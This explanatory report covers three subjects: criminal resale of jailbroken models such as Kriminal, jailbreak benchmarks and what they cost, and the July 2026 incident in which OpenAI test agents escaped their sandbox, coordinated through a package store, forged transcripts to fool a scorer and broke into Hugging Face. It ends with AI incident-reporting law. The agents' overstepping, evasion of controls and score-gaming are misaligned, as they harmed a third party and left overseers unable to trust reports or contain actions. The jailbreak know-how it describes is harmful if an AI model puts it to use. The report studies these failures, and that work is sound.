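ThreatDown, the business arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes, concluded that the chatbot Kriminal is a jailbroken model accessed through another company's API, although its operators described it on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". For ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, researchers read the code that Kriminal's site sends to visitors' browsers. They found a list of suppliers, each with a link to the page where the operators top up their credit, and a description of xAI's Grok as the main engine for all chats. When they asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name the underlying model, its reply was Grok 4. Its output also included its standing instructions, which tell the model to ignore any earlier instructions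 that would limit its output.

The code is much better evidence than the chatbot's answer, although SecureWorld treats them as two methods that confirm each other. Operators who deny reselling another company's model have little reason to plant a link to xAI's billing page in their own software, whereas, as ThreatDown warns, they could have scripted the chatbot's answer. The code lists versions of Grok 3, which doesn't quite match that answer, so the list may be out of date or the chatbot may have been wrong about its version. Kriminal still probably runs on Grok. The evidence that it also uses Claude is weaker. The code offers Claude for long documents, but ThreatDown could not tell how Kriminal got access to it, and the chatbot did not confirm its use.

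xAI made no public response that settles the matter. Its rules for Grok, updated five days before ThreatDown's article, ban jailbreaking and reselling the model's output. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reports that the company had not said whether it had acted against the accounts behind the service.

ThreatDown argues that services like this are hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part. The payment company, for example, sees a payment but not what it was for. xAI sees more because it receives the prompts. Kriminal adds the same block of text to every request, so xAI could search its records for it. But the operators could then reword the text, open another account or switch to one of the other models in their code.

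Kriminal's own unverified figures suggest a small business. The site claimed more than 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users, or about eight messages each. At 10 cents a message, customers would have paid about $1,840 in total.

### What buyers use these services for

Most buyers seem to want help with fraud. According to the security company Rapid7, customers of FraudGPT, an older service of the same kind, mostly use it to imitate companies' login pages, collect information about targets, and write deceptive emails and scam scripts, rather than to write complex malicious software. This lets scammers who write a language badly send large numbers of messages in it without obvious mistakes.

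By contrast, about two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study used AI for malicious software and similar tools. But the study covered only accounts banned for cyber misuse, which probably included few ordinary scammers, and Rapid7 described only the buyers of one underground product. Neither source shows how common each crime is overall.

Sexual images are another product, as the Storm-2139 case showed. Advertising is a weaker guide to demand. Kriminal's four personas, for example, show only what its operators expect to sell. Some sellers disown criminal uses. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes a chatbot that can supposedly write ransomware, though its creator insists it is for ethical hacking and threatens to ban customers who use it for phishing.

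Some buyers may only want cheap access. Researchers at Sophos, another security firm, found sellers on underground forums offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and noted that criminals short of money look for practical ways to get these tools. Buyers of these keys still need a jailbreak for anything the model refuses. Well-organised groups, like the one behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, can build their own tools and invent cover stories.

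### What the services add to free tools

ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose publishers labelled them uncensored or something similar. SiliconANGLE reports that people downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Nobody knows how many of those people were criminals, and many users have harmless reasons to dislike refusals. But a criminal can use a free model to write a convincing scam email without an account that a company could close.

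Kriminal mainly sells convenience. Its customers don't need to have a powerful computer, install a model or find a prompt that works, and they also get web search and somewhere to run code. Part of what they pay for is free elsewhere, since Kriminal's code lists Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, among the engines for its specialist agents. The Grok 3 versions in the code were well behind Grok 4.5, which was available by July, although ThreatDown calls the service frontier AI for the price of a streaming subscription. ThreatDown's article doesn't report any test of whether Kriminal's exploits work.

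Other sellers had resold Grok before. In 2025 Cato Networks, a security firm, traced a tool on a hacking forum to Grok. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes the tool as a wrapper around the model with instructions to bypass its guardrails. Cato traced another tool to Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral that buyers could have downloaded themselves. Sellers had asked up to $5,000 for tools of this sort, according to SC Media. If Kriminal offers much the same thing for $12.99 a month, the price has fallen a long way, as one would expect when the seller adds little besides a prompt and a payment page.

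The capability gain from Storm-2139 was probably small as well. In 2024, people could already make sexual images with free image generators run at home. DALL-E may have given better pictures or saved effort, but the main harm was to the people depicted, and the availability of other programs did not reduce it. A severity scale that starts from capability gain would miss most of that harm.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

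Sellers like Kriminal have to find a jailbreak before they can resell it, and FAR.AI has estimated how much that costs. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Some wrap the forbidden request in a story or an unfinished document. Others add a persona, encode the text or send a follow-up question. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

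The test used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions that outside experts had checked for legitimate uses, and half were plainly harmful. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field. To save money, they tried each combination on a few requests first and ran the full set only on those that did well.

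Three automatic judges, all running on a small OpenAI model, scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it was relevant and whether it contained enough of the expected harmful content. An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if it met all three criteria. The judges agreed with human labels on 89% of a sample of 600 answers. They counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the results below are more likely to understate the weaknesses than to exaggerate them.

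| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

If a share $p$ of combinations works, an attacker who tries them at random needs about $1/p$ attempts. For Grok 4.5 that is $1/0.063$, or about 16, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it is about 56. Dividing the estimated costs by these numbers gives roughly $4 to $5 per combination tested, though FAR.AI's calculation also accounts for jailbreaks that largely duplicate one another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a figure of $24 for Grok on cyberattacks alone. The $14,000 is a lower bound because a working combination could still exist after a thousand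 failures.

An expert red-teamer had far better odds. Of the 500 combinations they chose, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5. Someone selling jailbroken access could hire such an expert, and one working technique would serve every customer until the developer blocked it. Five subscribers at Kriminal's lowest price would cover the $58, not counting the cost of running the model.

Spending on one field doesn't necessarily protect the others. Timm and colleagues found that the expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. On Grok 4.5 they included none for biology, but about as many as before or more in the other four fields. The security company F5 Labs (2026) also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its own index in August. Such rankings can change quickly, and the newer Grok 4.7 is third on a later version of the index, F5 Labs'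 *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*.

### How often single attempts succeed

Gray Swan instead measures how often an attack succeeds on one attempt. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, updated on 2 December 2026, gives results for 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. These are the newest models with results for both.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
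| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^n$. This chance passes one half after 50 attempts when $p$ is 1.4%, and after 12 when $p$ is 5.7%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker may learn from each failure or may keep asking for something the model reliably refuses. The developer may also close the account. But iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

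Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack unidentified models for prizes. In the one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the participants, 1,179 people, broke at least one safeguard, and they averaged more than 130 breaks each. Most people who try to jailbreak a leading model seem to fail, which helps explain why some would pay for a jailbreak.

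Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings, though it is developing new safety benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model came last in the November competition, so this work doesn't seem to have made Gray Swan lenient.

FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's results are hard to compare because a technique that works on 3% of attempts would count in Gray Swan's figures but fall far below FAR.AI's 75% threshold. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still be unsafe against someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

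### What the tests leave out

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, because running them against every request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Researchers may have used them to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol less than a week after the leaderboard showed none. Cisco's results suggest that the omission is serious. Across 15 models, success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for one-message attacks and from 8% to 88% for attacks over several messages. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%.

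A model's settings also affect how easily it can be jailbroken, and a reseller can choose the most vulnerable ones. Cisco found that turning on the reasoning mode of one version of Grok cut the success rate of the longer attacks by 45 percentage points. FAR.AI mostly tested models at high reasoning levels, which it considers harder to attack.

FAR.AI also chose requests with little or no legitimate use. This makes scoring clearer but leaves out ambiguous requests like "fix this code", which Amazon's researchers used to get past Fable 5 in June. FAR.AI did not give the models tools to carry out an attack, so its results are weak evidence about a job that somebody splits into harmless-looking steps.

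The FAR.AI test measures whether a model answers, but not whether the answer would help. FAR.AI's staff checked that answers were specific and consistent, but they were not weapons experts and did not test whether the instructions would work. They built their lists of expected harmful content from the answers of a jailbroken open-weight DeepSeek model, so most of that information was available to people who had never paid to jailbreak Grok or Gemini. The leaderboard is a good comparison of safeguards, but the $58 figure does not show what it costs to gain a new ability to cause harm.

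FAR.AI's five fields include biological weapons and cyberattacks, the two areas where it says developers have put the most effort into safeguards. They do not include fraud or sexual images of real people, which criminals evidently pay for. Gray Swan has a category for harmful content, but its most prominent safeguard figures are for chemical and biological weapons. Safeguards against harms that get less attention may be far easier to bypass, as they were on the model described in *State of Jailbreaks*.

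## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, in closed environments without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

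This incident was a test-environment escape, not a jailbreak. Nobody outside OpenAI prompted the agents, stole access to them or asked them to attack Hugging Face. By contrast, GTG-1002's operators lied to Claude to get its help, and Kriminal's customers pay for a model that somebody else has tricked.

### A hacking test with no outside attacker

The agents were copies of language models that could run commands and work on one task for days. OpenAI gave them ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working exploit. Each agent had to break into a practice program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had got in. Each agent was told that it must use one particular flaw and would fail if it used another route.

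According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test without its usual cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. In the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreaks FAR.AI tried on it. That resistance was little help here, because FAR.AI tested whether people could persuade the model to do forbidden work, while ExploitGym assigned it hacking tasks.

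The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from a package store inside OpenAI's network. They shared this store and used it both to communicate and to get out.

Many of the tasks could not be done as instructed. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An agent with an impossible task and days of computing time left could pass only by finding another way.

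The messages between the agents were the closest thing to a jailbreak in this incident. According to OpenAI, one of the causes was that some agents' messages drew others away from their assigned goals. This resembles prompt injection, except that no hostile person wrote the instructions.

### What the agents reached

On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to read confidential information and then run their own commands there. Within 13 hours of running their first command, they had administrator-level access to several of the company's server clusters.

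By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets for the site, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials for the company's private network, cloud services and staff messaging. They also copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account, and put some private data in public repositories, at least once in encrypted form. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but nobody merged it.

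Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written while the company was still investigating, listed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials as affected. It reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. This mattered most to outsiders, because altered files could have spread the attack to many other organisations. OpenAI's later, more detailed account does not contradict this finding.

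On the way to Hugging Face, the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. They also stored files in an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, using a login that was already exposed online. OpenAI says that neither company's own infrastructure was compromised.

Most of the attack ended early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. The outside investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

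### How isolated agents came to cooperate

The best account of the agents' cooperation is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a joint investigation by two non-profits, METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. The investigation counted more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents between 8 and 13 July, or nearly 60 each on average.

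The main message board began with an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same package store and left them a request for ideas. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. The agents also developed ways to veto each other's plans and, after one accidentally posted under another's name, to sign messages.

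Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest. To find out how the test worked, agents often had to run experiments that could crash their environment or end their task. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little time left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent working alone could not have used the results of some of these experiments, because it would no longer have been running.

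*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary of the joint report, says that within four hours the agents had a way to pass any ExploitGym task by working out the flag without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts, the records of what each agent did, and reject a flag obtained that way. Over the next days, they worked mostly on making a false success look real. They learned to make a transcript show a different command or result from the real one. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained such fakes, and all the fakes they found were small trials.

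The agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they wrongly believed that the test checked transcripts for cheating, and they wanted to get past that check. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so an agent could have submitted the flag and received full marks.

When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the message board, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board were usually already looking for a way to cheat, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all agents that would attack a company if they could.

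### The warnings and the discovery

OpenAI could have learned about the agents' behaviour well before July. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in the package store asking others for a missing file, and by the next day other agents were finding such notes and leaving their own. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet, and an internal OpenAI team saw some of this around that time.

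On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the alarm to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the store. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the store, blocked the flaw they had used and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents were leaving messages in the new store. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

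Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked the company whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its role through a separate break-in on 19 July. Agents running on another unreleased model used material that the earlier agents had left behind to regain control of the package store, and other agents got further into OpenAI's research systems. A monitoring tool raised an alarm. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

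A week passed after the attack ended before anyone at OpenAI connected it to the company's own test. The agents did little to hide from people, and the transcripts contained their plans. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the reasoning was very explicit, but the company has tested the claim only in hindsight.

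### What each investigation could see

Hugging Face published a technical timeline in July. On 26 August, OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood published theirs. The three investigations relied on different evidence.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | About 17,600 recovered actions by the attackers | Its own network records, the agents' transcripts, and past training and test runs | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
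| Period | The intrusion into its systems | April to late July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Main gap | The agents' reasoning, which was on OpenAI's servers | No outsider has checked the whole account | The research model itself, its training, OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's response |
| What the agents wanted | To steal the test's solutions | To find solutions online | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |

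OpenAI, METR and Redwood agree that the agents attacked Hugging Face to do better on a test, and that the research model did most of the work. They also agree that agents turned to the message board because their tasks were impossible, and that the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer far more than they were trying to deceive any person.

Some of this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR and Redwood worked from material that OpenAI selected, and OpenAI drew on their findings for its own report. The evidence for the link between the two companies is stronger, because each company held part of it before they shared their findings. Hugging Face had found traces of OpenAI's package store and of the agents' storage account in its records, and it had already cancelled credentials that OpenAI then found in the agents' files.

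OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigators would study, which left out the training runs in May and the break-in of 19 July. It could remove any non-public information from their report and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from what they note in the text, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They took no payment but accepted computing credits, and used about $400,000 worth. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they got more data each time they told OpenAI that something was missing.

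Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, so they could not read the transcripts, many of which run to millions of words or word fragments. They instead used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They found no sign that it lied to them but aren't confident they would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages, which rest mostly on simple searches, are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of what agents were trying to do.

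### What the agents were after

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test solutions. Hugging Face qualified this with "as far as we were able to infer" because it could see what the agents took but not why. OpenAI, which had the agents' reasoning, also describes them as looking for solutions.

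METR and Redwood put more weight on the scorer. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. Asked to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. They add that the two motives were often hard to separate, because a record of another attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had judged it.

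These numbers alone give METR's reading only modest support. The better argument for it is that the agents could already produce the flags, and many had concluded there was no legitimate solution to steal. They thought they still needed a way past the scorer. METR's reading is therefore probably right about most agents, but some had no clear plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote only that it might find useful records and could help the others.

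If the agents had wanted only solutions, developers could protect a test by storing its answers securely, but an agent that wants to know how its scorer works may search anywhere that could hold a clue. Some of these agents looked for a connection between Hugging Face's servers and the practice programs they were supposed to attack, and found none.

The agents often wrote in their transcripts that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered alerting a human, but none did. This casts doubt on an early report in Fortune (2026), which suggested in July that the models may not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. The transcripts better support Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. One agent held back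 from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account.

### Escapes at other organisations

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests dating back to April. In one case, a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The tests were connected to the internet by mistake, so Anthropic's models, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to break out. A model in a hacking test might also mistake a real target for part of the exercise, although that would not excuse everything it did afterwards.

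Meta and Google have had test incidents too. Britain's AI Security Institute published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own hacking tests, an incident that involved 122 runs. Wijk and colleagues cite the report in noting that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI says the institute's incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

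By the end of July, METR had collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list includes both serious and minor behaviour, and it cannot be used to calculate a rate because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Still, the number of cases makes it hard to treat OpenAI's as a freak event. The Australian government's inquiries into an incident involving its Medicare portal bear on the question of who has to be told about such events.

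### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs within hours of the alarm on 19 July and blocked new ones the next day. By 23 July it had shut down work with the research model's family, except for one version that it found and shut down on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

OpenAI and Anthropic made wider pauses in August. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted hacking tests by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Neither company stopped selling its existing models.

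On 20 September another OpenAI agent got round the company's internet restrictions during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. This did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, but it happened after OpenAI had spent two months tightening its controls, and in a training run rather than a hacking test.

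### Badly built tests or models that overrun their limits

Much of the evidence suggests that the way OpenAI ran the test helped cause the incident. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks and let them run for days. It switched off its classifiers, which Wijk and colleagues think would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. All the agents shared one service, and staff who saw the warnings let the tests continue. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. It also reports that models attack infrastructure outside their task over 100 times less often when they have the instructions and controls of its public products, but it does not say which model it used for that comparison.

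Solvable tasks and separate package stores would probably have prevented this attack, but they would not have removed the behaviour behind it, which began outside hacking tests. The agent that first tried to break out in May had been asked to complete a spreadsheet and could not open the linked files. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes earned rewards in training by exploiting their environment, and that this probing became more common over at least one of the runs that produced the research model. In effect, the model had learned that a blocked route was something to get around. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends, as of security.

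The two explanations are compatible, but the second is more worrying. Faulty tests explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face that week, but not why they went ahead after writing that an attack was out of bounds. Developers can repair a test, but people will always give agents some impossible tasks in ordinary work, often without knowing it.

Investigators could measure how much each cause contributed by rerunning the research model in a sealed environment, varying whether the tasks were solvable and whether the model received the test's sparse instructions or the fuller ones OpenAI gives its public products. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data. OpenAI did not let METR and Redwood query the research model, and it says its own researchers have also lost access because it encrypted the model after the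 attack. Encrypting a model that had just broken into another company was sensible, but it has also prevented this experiment.

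## What must be reported, to whom and how fast

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face one day after learning of it. California's AI safety law did not require it to tell anyone, according to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but they mostly cover incidents that cause deaths, injuries or enormous financial damage. The European Union's rules cover more, but they leave some doubt about what a developer must report.

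### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, which only the largest models need. These developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, lists four kinds:

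- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

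A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

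The injury requirement leaves a large gap. If a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was harmed, and by then the agency might have had the model for months. SB 53 does not mention jailbreaks or outsiders who use a restricted model without accessing its weights, and developers would have to report either only if it led to one of the listed harms.

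SB 53 also leaves out risks from information that people can already get elsewhere, much as the jailbreak rating scales give no points for help that an attacker could find without the jailbreak. But under SB 53, the information must be available from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model such as GPT or Claude). A developer therefore could not use Anthropic's argument that Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 gave attackers nothing new because rival models could find the same flaws. This also means companies can't weaken this part of the law by releasing more capable models.

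A report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation when a developer fails to report, but only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them.

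The public can't get the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary. If the office has judged other incidents the way it judged the Hugging Face attack, the first summary may be nearly empty.

SB 53's section on whistleblowers has a wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that only damages property. This definition only helps decide which employees the section protects, and doesn't add to what the company must report.

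### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, bringing the act closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. New York's clause on deceptive models also matches California's, as given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

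New York mainly requires the same reports sooner. According to IRMI, which publishes for the insurance industry, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't put off reporting by prolonging its own investigation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These reports are also exempt from public disclosure, and the first anonymised summary is due in 2028.

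Illinois adopted much the same template on 6 July 2026, and its law also takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the final signing, covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law and sets a 72-hour reporting limit. Developers must report to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. These reports are also confidential.

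Illinois adds an annual audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first American requirement for independent safety audits of such models. Under the earlier text, audits begin in 2028, auditors see unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers whether the developer follows its published safety framework, including its plans for identifying and responding to incidents. It doesn't clearly cover whether the developer reported every incident it should have, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to check.

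### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The deadlines in days come from a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it in 2025.

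The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, or has a reasonably likely suspicion that it was.

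Serious cybersecurity breaches include "cyberattacks" and the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which covers theft and a model copying itself, even if nobody is injured. The initial report must describe the chain of events and the harm. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer's analysis of the cause must include the inputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. Signatories must also keep records before anything goes wrong because, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time a developer notices an incident.

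The code's definitions have a weakness. Where the code and the Act define the same term, the Act's definition takes precedence, and the Act defines a serious incident by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The theft of a model's weights might cause none of these harms at first. To avoid reporting a theft, a developer could argue that it was not a serious incident, even though the code sets a deadline for reporting such thefts. Latham & Watkins wrote that the code left open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

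A developer that breaches its duties under the Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, far above New York's. The Act's confidentiality rules protect the reports, and the code does not require developers to publish them.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Their providers report to national market surveillance authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says one aim of this reporting is to warn those authorities early about harmful patterns. If a company built a hiring tool on Claude and the tool caused serious harm, the company would have to report under these rules, and Anthropic might separately have to report to the AI Office.

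| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the code |
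| Must somebody be hurt before stolen weights count? | Yes | Yes, as in California | No, under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Are reports public? | No, but a yearly anonymised summary | No, but a yearly anonymised summary | No |

### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for testing leading models. Officials may learn from these tests what a model can do, but not how people later use it. According to the Associated Press, the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September covers internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, so a company would face no penalty for ignoring it.

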